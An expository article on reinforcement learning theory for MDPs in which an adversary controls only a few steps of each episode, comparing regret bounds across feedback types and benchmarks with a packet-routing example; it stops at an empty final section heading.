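# Reinforcement learning when only a few steps of each episode are adversarial

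## What does it mean for an environment to be adversarial at only a few steps?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and brings a reward or penalty, and over many attempts the agent learns which decisions lead to good results. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next situation is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present situation and the agent's action. Most of the theory also assumes that these probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, which lets the agent learn them by counting outcomes.

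That last assumption can fail in one place and hold everywhere else. For example, a communication network may behave predictably except at a single router that an intruder controls. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) models such situations. At most steps of an attempt, the transition probabilities are unknown to the agent but stay the same from one attempt to the next. At a few fixed steps, an adversary may change them by any amount on each attempt. The aim is to determine how well an agent can still learn and how much harder each adversarial step makes the problem.

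### A packet crossing a network

Suppose an agent routes K packets through a small network, one at a time. Each packet's crossing is an episode with a horizon of H = 4 steps, and the agent makes one decision at each step. The state is the router holding the packet. Every packet enters at the same gateway, and each later layer has two routers, north and south, so the number of states at each of those steps is S = 2. The actions are the two outgoing links, upper and lower, so A = 2. The loss at each step is the delay on the chosen link, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the total loss for a crossing is between 0 and 4.

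The chosen link does not fully determine where the packet goes. From the gateway, the upper link might lead to the north router 90% of the time and to the south router the other 10%, when congestion diverts traffic. The transition function $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The packet leaves the network after the fourth and last decision, so it moves between routers only three times. There are therefore transition functions only for steps 1 to H − 1.

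A policy is a rule for choosing links, possibly with some randomness. A Markov policy looks at the current step and the current router and at nothing else: "in the third layer, at the south router, take the upper link." A history-dependent policy may also use the path the packet has followed so far. The value of a policy π, under a transition function p and a loss function ℓ, is its expected total loss over one episode:

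$$V^{\pi}(p,\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ell_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Since the numbers are losses, lower is better.

### Putting an adversary at one step

Now let an intruder take over the second layer. In the notation of Schlisselberg and colleagues, $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ is a set of adversarial steps chosen from 1 to H − 1, and Λ is the number of steps in it. Write $p^k$ and $\ell^k$ for the transition and loss functions in force during episode k. The model requires that

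$$p_h^k = p_h^{\text{stat}}\quad\text{for every episode } k \text{ and every } h\notin\boldsymbol{\Lambda},$$

where $p_h^{\text{stat}}$ is some fixed function that the learner does not know. For steps inside $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ it requires nothing. In the network $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}=\{2\}$ and Λ = 1. The moves out of the first and third layers follow the same odds in every crossing. The move out of the second layer may send upper-link traffic north in one episode and south in the next, or may depend on a coin toss.

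The losses have no such restriction and may change arbitrarily from episode to episode at all H steps.

The adversary faces some restrictions, which limit the real systems the model fits. It cannot attack step 2 in one episode and step 3 in the next unless both steps count as adversarial from the start. Within an episode, its transition function depends only on the current state and action, so the intruder cannot treat a packet differently because of the route it took. Adversarial status also applies to whole steps, so if the intruder controls just one of the two second-layer routers, the whole layer still counts as adversarial.

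Schlisselberg and colleagues motivate this setting with three examples: a specific vulnerable router in a communication network, a robot whose path has a few obstacles, and cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) in which particular steps are open to faults or attacks. They list these in one sentence without developing them. They introduce the idea in terms of a small subset of "states (or time steps in the episode)", but their definition covers only time steps. The router fits this definition well if every packet reaches it after the same number of hops, and so would a production line that runs its stages in a fixed order. The robot fits less well. If it can reach the obstacle anywhere between step 5 and step 12, depending on its route and speed, then eight steps are adversarial instead of one.

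### What the learner sees, and when

Each episode k runs as follows.

1. The learner commits to a strategy $\pi^k$. For each step, and each path that could lead up to it, the strategy gives a probability for every action.
2. The episode starts in the fixed initial state, here the gateway.
3. At step h the learner observes the current state, draws an action from the probabilities its strategy gives for the path so far, and the next state follows according to $p_h^k$. This repeats until step H.
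4. The learner receives its feedback on the episode and uses it to choose $\pi^{k+1}$.

The learner never sees $p^k$ or $\ell^k$ before it acts. During the crossing it sees where the adversarial step has put the packet, and it can use this in later steps of the same episode. Whether each loss arrives at its own step or only at the end makes no difference here, because the learner fixes its strategy beforehand, and that strategy depends only on states and actions.

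The feedback in line 4 can be more or less informative. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only its own packet's trace: the routers it visited, the links it took, and the delay on each of those links. (The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a gambler's choice among slot machines in which the gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.) If the packet took the upper link at the compromised router and ended up south, the learner cannot tell where the lower link would have led, or whether the upper link always leads south or does so only half the time. With full-information feedback on the losses, after the episode the learner sees the delay on every link at every step. With full-information feedback on the transitions, it sees all of $p^k$, including what the intruder would have done to packets that were never sent. A learner can have one kind of full information without the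 other, and this distinction matters a great deal in fully adversarial environments. The algorithms for partially adversarial environments need only bandit feedback on both losses and transitions.

### Regret

No learner can promise a small total loss when an adversary sets the delays, since the adversary could set them all to 1. The usual yardstick is therefore relative. Regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the total expected loss of the best single policy, picked with hindsight and kept for all K episodes. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of Markov policies, the Markov regret is

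$$\mathcal{R}_K^{\mathcal{M}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}V^{\pi^k}(p^k,\ell^k)-\min_{\pi\in\mathcal{M}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}V^{\pi}(p^k,\ell^k),$$

and with $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of history-dependent policies, the history-dependent regret is

$$\mathcal{R}_K^{\mathcal{H}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}V^{\pi^k}(p^k,\ell^k)-\min_{\pi\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}V^{\pi}(p^k,\ell^k).$$

The minimum is taken outside the sum over episodes, so the comparison policy is chosen in hindsight but must stay the same in every episode. It is therefore much weaker than one that could change each episode with advance knowledge of what the adversary will do.

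Every Markov policy is also a history-dependent policy that ignores the history, so $\mathcal{R}_K^{\mathcal{H}}$ is never smaller than $\mathcal{R}_K^{\mathcal{M}}$, and any upper bound on the first also bounds the second. The gap between them can grow linearly in K, even with only one adversarial step. Suppose that the second layer sends every packet to the north router of the third layer in odd-numbered episodes and to the south router in even-numbered ones. Both routers forward the packet to the same exit router. There, the upper link has loss 0 in odd episodes and 1 in even ones, the lower link has the reverse, and all other losses are zero. Every Markov policy loses K/2 in total, because its choice at the exit router can't depend on which third-layer router the packet came through. A history-dependent policy can use that information to choose the link with zero loss in every episode.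 A learner that loses K/2 thus has a Markov regret of zero and a history-dependent regret of K/2.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example in which the difficulty comes entirely from the transitions. Two transition functions alternate over five episodes, and a state early in each episode reveals which one is in use. The best Markov policy averages a loss of 2/5 per episode, while a history-dependent policy averages 0. They conclude that the history-dependent benchmark is the right one when transitions are adversarial. It is certainly more demanding, and the bounds will reflect the difficulty of meeting it.

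If all transitions are fixed, history-dependent policies have no advantage over Markov policies. The path then carries no information about which losses apply in the current episode, and the total loss of any policy equals K times its loss in a single ordinary MDP with the average loss function. Such an MDP always has an optimal Markov policy. History helps when an early outcome that varies between episodes is correlated with something later that also varies.

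The formulas evaluate the comparison policy on the same $p^k$ and $\ell^k$ that the learner faced, which makes sense only if the adversary would have made the same choices against that policy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain this problem in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* for a simpler setting with one decision per round. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices in advance, so the loss in a round depends on the learner's current action and not on earlier ones. An adaptive adversary may react to everything the learner has done so far. For example, it could assign zero loss to every action in the first round, and then in every later round assign every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was a particular action y, and 0 otherwise. A learner that starts with y incurs a loss of 1 in every later round, but its regret is zero because all actions have the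 same loss in each round. It would have incurred no loss if it had started with any other action.

Arora and colleagues define a stricter quantity, policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost had it played the alternative from the start. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. Much of the literature on MDPs avoids the issue by assuming an oblivious adversary. In Wang and colleagues' version, the adversary chooses all transitions and losses in advance, knowing the learner's algorithm but not the random draws still to come. Schlisselberg and colleagues do not specify whether their adversary is oblivious or adaptive. Their regret has its plain meaning only if the adversary is oblivious, so the examples here assume that it is.

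A typical guarantee says that regret is at most $c\sqrt{K}$, where c depends on H, S, A and Λ but not on the number of episodes. Dividing by K gives the average excess loss per episode,

$$\frac{\mathcal{R}_K}{K}\le\frac{c}{\sqrt{K}},$$

and this tends to zero. With c = 10, the learner's total excess is at most 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.1 per episode; after a million episodes the total may have reached 10,000, but that is only 0.01 per episode. Regret that grows in proportion to K means, by contrast, that the learner goes on making the same average mistake for ever. The constant deserves as much attention as the square root. Bringing the guaranteed average excess down to ε takes $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so if c is exponential in something, so is the waiting time.

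### High loss with zero regret

None of this bounds the harm an intruder can do. In the network, suppose that a packet reaching the south router of the third layer is stuck on a slow path and loses 1 at each of the last two steps. There is no loss on the north side or in the first two steps. The agent's only decision that matters is which link to take at step 2.

If the adversary sends both links south in every episode, each crossing has a loss of 2, and 10,000 crossings have a total loss of 20,000. This is the worst possible outcome, but the regret is zero because every policy has the same total.

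Suppose instead that the upper link always leads north and the lower link always leads south. A learner that always takes the lower link again loses 20,000, but this time it could have avoided the loss. The best fixed policy loses nothing, so the regret is also 20,000.

An adversary can also toss a fair coin before each episode to decide which of the two links leads south. Whatever the learner does, it picks the bad link about half the time and loses about 10,000 in total, whereas a learner that knew each toss in advance would lose nothing. By chance, one link will have been bad slightly less often than the other, and always taking that link would have lost about 9,920. The regret is therefore about 80, close to the square root of 10,000, and no learner can do better on average.

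A regret guarantee means that the learner will eventually do about as well as the best fixed rule, but even that rule may do badly in the environment. Finding how much loss an attacker can force with a limited number of interventions requires a different calculation, which gives the total loss when the agent plans for the worst case.

### The two ends of the scale

At Λ = 0 no transition is adversarial, but the adversary still chooses the losses. This setting is called an adversarial MDP, and Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour began its study in 2009. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) gave the first algorithm whose regret under bandit feedback matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The regret grows as $H\sqrt{HSAK}$ when S counts the states at each step (the paper counts the states of all steps together, which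 absorbs the extra H under the root). This bound is polynomial in the size of the problem; for example, doubling the horizon multiplies it by less than three.

At the other extreme, Λ = H − 1 and the adversary controls every move. A learner that sees only its own trajectories then has regret that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The partially adversarial model covers the cases in between. The main result of Schlisselberg and colleagues is that the exponent in the bound then depends on the number of adversarial steps, Λ, rather than the episode length, H. For an episode of fifty steps, two of them adversarial, the exponent would be about two, compared with about fifty in the fully adversarial bound.

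## How much can an agent be hurt if every step is adversarial?

Even if an adversary chooses every transition (Λ = H − 1), the learner can bring its average excess loss per episode down towards zero. How long this takes depends mainly on whether the learner sees each episode's transition function afterwards. The Markov regret is polynomial in the horizon if it does, and exponential if it sees only its own trajectories. Seeing the full losses makes much less difference.

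Schlisselberg and colleagues worked out the Markov regret for all four combinations of feedback. In the table, "shown" means full-information feedback and "hidden" means bandit feedback. The last column gives the factor by which the expression grows when the horizon doubles from 20 to 40 steps, with two actions.

| Losses | Transitions | Markov regret over K episodes | Growth from H = 20 to H = 40 |
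|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | $\Theta(\sqrt{H^3SK\log A})$ | 2.8 |
| hidden | shown | between $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ and $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK\log A}$ | 2.8 |
| shown | hidden | at least $\sqrt{A^{H-1}SK}$ | 1,024 |
| hidden | hidden | about $\sqrt{A^HSK}$ | 1,024 |

The symbol Θ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

### When the learner sees the transitions

With everything shown, the learner can work out after each episode what every policy would have lost in it. It can therefore treat the policies as a panel of experts and use a standard method called Hedge. Hedge gives each policy a weight, shrinks the weight exponentially as the policy's losses add up, and draws the next episode's policy with probability proportional to weight. With N experts whose losses lie between 0 and H, its regret is of order $H\sqrt{K\log N}$. A deterministic Markov policy picks one of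 A actions at each of HS combinations of step and state, so there are $A^{HS}$ such policies. Only the logarithm of this enormous number matters, and the regret comes to

$$H\sqrt{K\cdot HS\log A}=\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}.$$

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) applies this idea to a learner that acts in one unbroken run of T rounds, without episodes. Changing policy can itself add to the regret in this setting, because the new policy has to start from wherever the old one ended up. The algorithm therefore switches policy with probability at most $\sqrt{\log N/T}$ per round. The paper also assumes that the influence of the starting state fades by a constant factor in every round, whatever transitions the adversary picks. The regret bound is $(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log N}+\log N$,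 where τ is larger the more slowly that influence fades. When episodes restart from a fixed state, the learner doesn't need to limit switching, and the assumption about fading isn't needed either.

No algorithm can improve on a regret of $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$ by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Schlisselberg and colleagues divide the K episodes into roughly HS blocks, one for each combination of a state s and a step h in the first half of the episode. In each block, the adversary sends the learner straight to s and holds it there until step h, when the learner's action determines the rest of the episode. A bad action traps the learner in a state with a loss of 1 at every step of the second half, while a good action leads to a state with no losses. Which actions are bad changes from episode to episode, so the learner must repeatedly choose among A actions, losing about H/2 whenever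 it chooses a bad one. Each block lasts K/(HS) episodes and has regret of order $H\sqrt{K\log A/(HS)}$. Adding up the regret over the HS blocks gives $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$.

If the losses are hidden, the learner can't compute what the other policies would have lost, but it can still compute how likely each was to visit each state and take each action, because it observes the transition function. It therefore divides each loss it suffers by the probability that its current mix of policies visits that state and takes that action. This gives more weight to losses on rarely visited pairs and makes the loss estimates correct on average for every policy. The extra noise in these estimates raises the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$. For the lower bound, Schlisselberg and colleagues replace each guessing game with a bandit problem, which gives $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, a factor of $\sqrt{S\log A}$ below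 the upper bound.

This lower bound equals $H\sqrt{HSAK}$, the rate Li and Tsuchiya reached for fixed but unknown transitions. So if an adversary has to disclose its transitions after each episode, the learner's regret is at most a factor of $\sqrt{S\log A}$ larger than in a fixed environment that the learner has to explore.

Schlisselberg and colleagues add that the lower bounds for shown transitions hold even if the learner knows the transitions in advance. This is clear when the losses are hidden, because in that construction each action leads to its own state and only the losses in those states vary. In their construction for shown losses, however, the transitions determine which action is bad, so a learner who knew them in advance would have no regret. With enough states, the claim can still be proved for shown losses by using the hidden-loss construction and showing the losses after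 each episode.

### A secret sequence of actions

The exponential appears when the learner sees only where its own actions led. The proof needs only two states per step, and a network with H = 3 decisions shows how it works. As before, each layer after the gateway has a north and a south router, and each router has an upper and a lower link. The adversary draws one secret sequence of links at random and keeps it for all K episodes. In this example, the sequence is upper, lower, upper. Each episode then runs as follows.

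1. The adversary tosses a coin for the second layer and another for the third. Each coin decides which router in that layer is "good" in this episode; the other is "bad". The gateway counts as good.
2. From a good router, the secret link leads to the good router in the next layer, and the other link leads to the bad one.
3. From a bad router, both links lead to the bad router in the next layer.
4. Only the last step has a loss, which is 0 or 1. If the packet is at the good router and the learner takes the secret link, the loss is 1 with probability 1/2 − ε. In all other cases it is 1 with probability 1/2.

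Suppose the coins make south good in the second layer and north good in the third. A learner that plays upper, lower, upper sends its packet through south and then north, and gets slightly better odds at the end. If it starts with the lower link instead, the packet goes through north and then south, and the odds don't improve. The learner can't tell which of these happened, because the first link, right or wrong, leads to the south router in half of the episodes. The same is true in the third layer. Whatever the learner does, it sees two fair coin tosses followed by a loss, and a sequence with two correct links out of three has exactly the same odds as one with none.

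So the learner faces a bandit problem with eight arms, one for each sequence of links. To tell an arm with an advantage of ε from the rest takes about 1/ε² tries per arm, or M/ε² episodes for M arms. The adversary sets ε at about $\sqrt{M/K}$, which makes K episodes barely too few. The learner then gives away about ε per episode throughout, and its regret is of order

$$\varepsilon K=\sqrt{MK}=\sqrt{A^HK}.$$

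With eight arms and 10,000 episodes, ε is about 0.028 and the regret about 283, up to a constant factor.

If the learner could recognise the good routers, it could test the links one layer at a time. That would reduce the options to test from eight to six here, and from 1,048,576 to 40 at H = 20. The learner could recognise the good routers if it saw the transition functions. In every layer between the gateway and the last layer, the bad router is the one whose two links lead to the same place, the bad router of the next layer. A single episode would then reveal every link of the secret sequence except the last.

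Seeing the losses helps the learner much less. No hidden move follows the last decision, so a full table of losses shows the loss each link would have given there, and over many episodes the learner finds the last link of the sequence. The other H − 1 links stay hidden, so the lower bound for shown losses and hidden transitions is $\sqrt{A^{H-1}SK}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues give no separate upper bound for this case. But a learner can ignore the extra information and use the algorithm for hidden losses, so the best achievable regret is within a factor of $\sqrt{A}$ of the lower bound, apart from polynomial factors in H.

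The factor S comes from running several copies of the construction. The adversary groups the S states of each step into S/2 pairs, gives each pair its own secret sequence, and spends 2K/S episodes on each. One Markov policy can store all the secrets, since they concern different states. The total regret is

$$\frac S2\cdot\sqrt{A^H\cdot\frac{2K}{S}}=\sqrt{\frac{A^HSK}{2}}.$$

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proved a bound of this kind for two states and two actions. Its construction is modelled on a combination lock, and the right action depends on both the learner's current state and the secret string. The bound is $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ up to a constant. Until K reaches about $2^H$, or about a million episodes when H = 20, the regret is proportional to K and the learner has made no real progress. Remembering the path it has taken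 doesn't help the learner, because the path carries no information.

Tian and colleagues study Markov games, which are MDPs with a second player whose actions also affect the transitions and losses. To the learner, an opponent that changes its policy between episodes looks just like an adversary that changes the transitions, so many results carry over between the two settings.

In the proofs above, the adversary draws a new arrangement of good routers for every layer in every episode. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that even an opponent that picks at random from only H Markov policies can force regret of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$, if the learner sees the opponent's actions but not its policies. They also prove that an opponent that can react to the full history of the episode can force regret of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ without ever changing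 its policy. The partially adversarial model excludes this second kind of opponent because the model's transitions depend only on the current state and action.

### Why hidden transitions make it no worse than that

A learner could treat each of the $A^{HS}$ Markov policies as a separate bandit arm, but its regret would then be of order $\sqrt{A^{HS}K}$, up to the scale of the losses, which is far above the lower bound. Schlisselberg and colleagues avoid this with a version of EXP4, a method that combines Hedge with bandit feedback. Their version uses each episode to test many policies at once.

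The three-step network has five combinations of step and router, one for the gateway and two for each later layer, so there are $2^5=32$ deterministic Markov policies. An episode visits only three routers, and four of the 32 policies make the same choices there as the policy in use. If the adversary's moves are deterministic (which simplifies the proof but is not essential), all four would have sent the packet along the same path and suffered the same loss. With ten routers in each later layer, there would be $2^{21}$ policies, about two million, and each episode would give the loss of about 260,000 of them, although there would still be only eight different action sequences.

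After each episode, EXP4 takes the total loss and divides it by the combined probability of all policies that agree with the observed choices. Every one of those policies gets this number as its estimated loss, and every other policy gets zero. The estimates are right on average, and their noise depends on the number of action sequences, $A^H$, instead of the number of policies. For a learning rate η, which sets how strongly each new loss changes the weights, the analysis gives

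$$\mathcal R_K^{\mathcal M}\le\frac{HS\log A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\,KA^HH^2.$$

The first term is the logarithm of the number of policies, divided by η, and the second is the regret due to the noise. The best η makes the two terms equal, which gives a bound of order $\sqrt{H^3SA^HK\log A}$.

Schlisselberg and colleagues state the bound as $\tilde O(\sqrt{A^HSK})$. The tilde conventionally hides logarithms, but here it also hides a factor of $H^3$ under the root. This hardly matters for long episodes, where $A^H$ is much larger than the missing factor, but it does for short ones. With two actions and ten steps, the factor missing under the root, $H^3\log A$, is about 693, while $A^H$ is 1,024, so the upper bound is about 26 times the stated expression. The upper and lower bounds match in their exponential part, in S and in K, but not in polynomial factors of H.

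### Competing with policies that remember

All of these bounds compare the learner with the best Markov policy. In the five-episode example from Wang and colleagues, the right final action depends on which of two middle states the agent passed through. The best Markov policy's final action cannot depend on the middle state, so it loses 2/5 per episode on average, while a policy with memory loses nothing.

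A learner that wants to keep up with history-dependent policies faces exponential regret even if it sees everything. Liu and colleagues prove this with a very simple Markov game. It has a single state, H steps, and two actions, 0 and 1, for each player. Each player sees the other's earlier moves. Only the last step counts: the learner loses 1 if its action differs from the opponent's and nothing if the two agree. (In the terms of an MDP, the opponent's latest move takes the place of the state.)

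In each episode the opponent plays a fresh random string of H bits. The learner can only guess the last bit, so it loses 1/2 per episode on average. Seeing the string afterwards doesn't help, because the next string is independent of it. The best history-dependent policy in hindsight can store, for each opening of H − 1 bits that came up, the last bit that followed. There are $2^{H-1}$ possible openings, so with fewer than $2^{H-2}$ episodes, the chance that a given episode shares its opening with any other is below one half. If an opening came up only once, the stored bit is always right. If it came up several times, the policy stores the more frequent last bit, which is right at least half of the time. On average, the policy is therefore right in at least three quarters of the episodes, compared with one half for the learner. The regret over K episodes is at least K/4 as long as K is below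 $2^{H-2}$, which is more than 268 million for episodes of 30 steps.

This is an odd sort of regret, though, because the policy that the learner fails to match has memorised random strings and would do no better than guessing in a new episode. In Wang and colleagues' example, the middle state contains real information that would remain useful for as long as the pattern lasted. Both count equally toward history-dependent regret. The advantage of pure memorisation fades only when there are far more episodes than possible histories, leaving the value of information that the learner could have used.

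Revealing the opponent's policy does help against the weaker benchmark of Markov policies. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret in this setting is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$, up to logarithms, even if the opponent's policies depend on history. This is further evidence that hidden dynamics cause the exponential term in Markov regret.

For history-dependent policies they find one favourable case, in which the opponent draws on only a small number n of different policies and reveals the one it used after each episode. The best history-dependent policy in hindsight is then a best response to some mixture of those n policies, so the learner needs to consider only such best responses. The regret is of order

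$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{nSAH^3K}+\sqrt{n^2H^2K},$$

again up to logarithms. An adversary that alternates between two transition functions, as in the five-episode example, would be easy to deal with if it revealed them. The random-string opponent has $2^H$ policies, and there the bound is useless.

### Learning without estimating the transitions

The learner faces both difficulties when the transitions are hidden and the comparison includes every history-dependent policy. Wang and colleagues showed that sublinear regret is still possible, using an algorithm called AD-FTRL ("adversarial dynamics follow-the-regularized-leader").

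Most earlier algorithms for changing transitions estimate a central or average transition function and plan with it. Against an unrestricted adversary, this average can be very misleading. Suppose that in odd-numbered episodes every packet goes north first, and the next move takes packets from north to exit X and from south to exit Y. In even-numbered episodes every packet goes south first, and the next move takes packets from south to X and from north to Y. Every packet ends up at X. But in the average transition function, a packet goes north or south with equal probability and reaches X from either router only half of the time, so a learner that planned with this average would wrongly expect half of its packets to end up at Y.

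AD-FTRL works with whole trajectories instead. The probability of a trajectory τ is a product of two parts. One part, $\Pi_\pi(\tau)$, multiplies the probabilities with which the policy takes each action along the way. The other, $F_k(\tau)$, multiplies the transition probabilities in episode k. With $\ell^k(\tau)$ for the total loss along τ, the value of a policy is

$$V^\pi(p^k,\ell^k)=\sum_\tau \Pi_\pi(\tau)\,F_k(\tau)\,\ell^k(\tau).$$

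The learner controls only the first factor and knows it exactly. What it needs to estimate is the product $L_k(\tau)=F_k(\tau)\,\ell^k(\tau)$, and for this it uses a single observed trajectory:

$$\hat L_k(\tau)=\frac{\ell^k(\tau)}{\gamma+\Pi_{\pi^k}(\tau)}\ \text{ for the observed trajectory, and 0 for all others.}$$

When the learner observes τ, it divides the loss by $\Pi_{\pi^k}(\tau)$ (ignoring the small constant γ for now). Because it observes τ with probability $\Pi_{\pi^k}(\tau)F_k(\tau)$, the average of the estimate is exactly $F_k(\tau)\ell^k(\tau)$, even though the learner never knew or estimated the transition probabilities. This division is called importance weighting. For example, if the learner chose each of three actions with probability 1/2 and lost 2, the estimate for that trajectory is 2 ÷ 1/8 = 16, and the estimate for every other trajectory is zero. Single estimates are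 therefore very imprecise. The constant γ keeps them from becoming enormous when the learner happens to take a very unlikely series of actions, but it also introduces a small downward bias.

For the next episode, the algorithm picks the history-dependent policy that minimizes the sum of the estimated losses so far and a penalty that discourages committing to a few trajectories too early. It also gives every action at least a small probability. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and, as before, polynomial factors of H.

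The EXP4 calculation helps explain the size of this expression. The noise term still contributes $A^H$, because it depends on the number of action sequences, but the number of policies is larger. A Markov policy has one choice for each of the HS combinations of step and state. A policy with memory has one for each path of states, and there are about $S^H$ paths (Wang and colleagues let the first state vary too). If $S^H\log A$ replaces $HS\log A$ in the bound, the regret becomes $\sqrt{S^HA^HK}$, apart from factors of H and log A. So $S^H$ comes from allowing memory in the comparison class, and $A^H$ comes from the hidden transitions.

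Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. They fix a secret history-dependent policy and list the state paths it could produce. For each path, the adversary has a transition function that leads the learner along that path to a good final state as long as the learner follows the secret policy. Once the learner deviates, its next states are random. The adversary draws one of these transition functions in each episode, so the learner has to discover the right actions for each history separately. If only the last action were unknown, this would be a bandit problem with about $S^H$ contexts and $A$ actions in each, and the regret would be of order $\sqrt{S^HAK}$. Proving the full $(SA)^H$ dependence takes a longer statistical argument, because the right actions for one history can reveal part of the policy for others.

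The resulting lower bound on regret is $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}/128$ once K exceeds $4(SA)^H\log K$. Below that threshold, regret is proportional to K up to logarithmic factors. With two states, two actions and ten steps, the threshold is tens of millions of episodes. Wang and colleagues concede that their algorithm may have limited use in practice, especially where data are scarce.

Some of this might have followed from older work on extensive-form games, which are games written out as a tree, such as poker. Regret bounds exist for these games when players have perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have seen and done. Liu and colleagues state that such results "do not directly apply" to Markov games, because different paths in a Markov game can lead to the same state, while only one path leads to each node of a tree. Histories do form a tree, however, so one could treat each history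 as a node and run an extensive-form algorithm on the result, though the tree's size would be exponential in H. Liu and colleagues do not pursue this, and their remark does not settle whether the older bounds already implied the rate $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$.

### Settling for the minimax value

Tian and colleagues respond to the exponential lower bound by giving the learner an easier target. In a Markov game, the minimax value V* is the lowest expected loss that the learner could guarantee against every possible opponent if it knew the rules of the game. They measure regret against this value:

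$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V^{\pi^k}(p^k,\ell^k)-V^*\big).$$

The policy that guarantees V* is one of the candidates for best fixed policy in hindsight, so regret measured against V* is never larger than ordinary regret.

Their algorithm, V-OL, never sees the opponent's actions. For every step and state it keeps an optimistic estimate of the value from there on, and it runs a small bandit algorithm to choose among the A actions. The loss it gives to an action combines what it has just observed with the estimated value of the next state. Because it keeps no record for pairs of actions, it has no need to know what the opponent did. The regret is of order

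$$H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}+H^2S$$

up to logarithms, once K is at least $H^3SA$. Every factor is polynomial, and the number of actions open to the opponent doesn't appear at all.

V-OL's regret bound grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $K^{1/2}$ because the algorithm gives more weight to recent episodes, since an opponent can change its behaviour. A parameter G controls how much more. The analysis bounds the regret by the sum of $\sqrt{GH^5SAK}$, $KH/G$ and $H^2S$, ignoring logarithms. With G = 1, the setting in an earlier algorithm for training both players together, the middle term is linear in K, so the guarantee is worthless. A larger G reduces that term but increases the first one, and the best choice of G gives $K^{2/3}$. Tian and colleagues leave open whether a sharper bound is possible.

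The learner gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. A player that always chose paper would win every game in the first half and draw the rest. The minimax strategy picks each move with equal probability and breaks even on average. A learner that also only breaks even has no regret by the weaker measure.

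If the adversary fully controls the transitions, the weaker measure may be trivial to satisfy. In the secret-sequence construction, an opponent with unlimited power could send every packet to the bad router, so V* is 1/2, and any policy achieves that. In the network where the intruder can send every packet down the slow southern path, the minimax value is likewise the worst possible loss, so no learner can do worse. The guarantee is informative only when the rules of the game limit what the opponent can do.

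## Why do bounds based on a total corruption budget fail when one step is always attacked?

Tian and colleagues got around the exponential lower bound by giving the learner an easier target. A larger body of work limits the adversary instead. It assumes a fixed base MDP that an adversary can alter by a limited total amount, C, over all K episodes. The best of these results bound the regret by order √K + C, which is a strong guarantee if the adversary acts rarely. But if the adversary keeps changing one step from episode to episode, C grows in proportion to K, and so does the bound, even if all the other steps stay the same.

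### Measuring the corruption

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure changes to the transitions by

$$C^P=\min_{p'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\max_{s,a}\big\|p_h^k(\cdot\mid s,a)-p'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1 .$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Suppose the base model sends upper-link traffic north 90% of the time, and in one episode the adversary sends all of it south. The sum is |0 − 0.9| + |1 − 0.1| = 1.8. This sum cannot exceed 2, so C^P is at most 2K(H − 1). At each step, C^P includes only the largest change across all state-action pairs, so rewriting one router adds as much to C^P as rewriting its whole layer.

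The base model p′ is whichever fixed transition function makes the total smallest. An adversary that makes the same change in every episode has a C^P of zero, because the altered environment can serve as the base. C^P grows only if the adversary varies its changes. If it sends all traffic north in odd episodes and south in even ones, the differences from any fixed p′ add up to at least 2 over each pair of episodes, so C^P grows by 1 per episode on average.

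Other papers measure C differently:

- Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, count the corrupted episodes, however large or small the change in each.
- Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up differences much as Jin and colleagues do, but from a given base MDP instead of the best-fitting one.
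- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, count corrupted time steps in their slides, although the published abstract speaks of corrupted episodes. Their adversary falsifies the state and reward that the agent observes.
- Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take the largest change anywhere in the episode and multiply it by H. One fully rewritten step then counts as much as thirty.
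- Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, use the largest relative change in the probability of any next state. Their adversary may not send the agent anywhere that the base model rules out.

### From C√K + C² to √K + C

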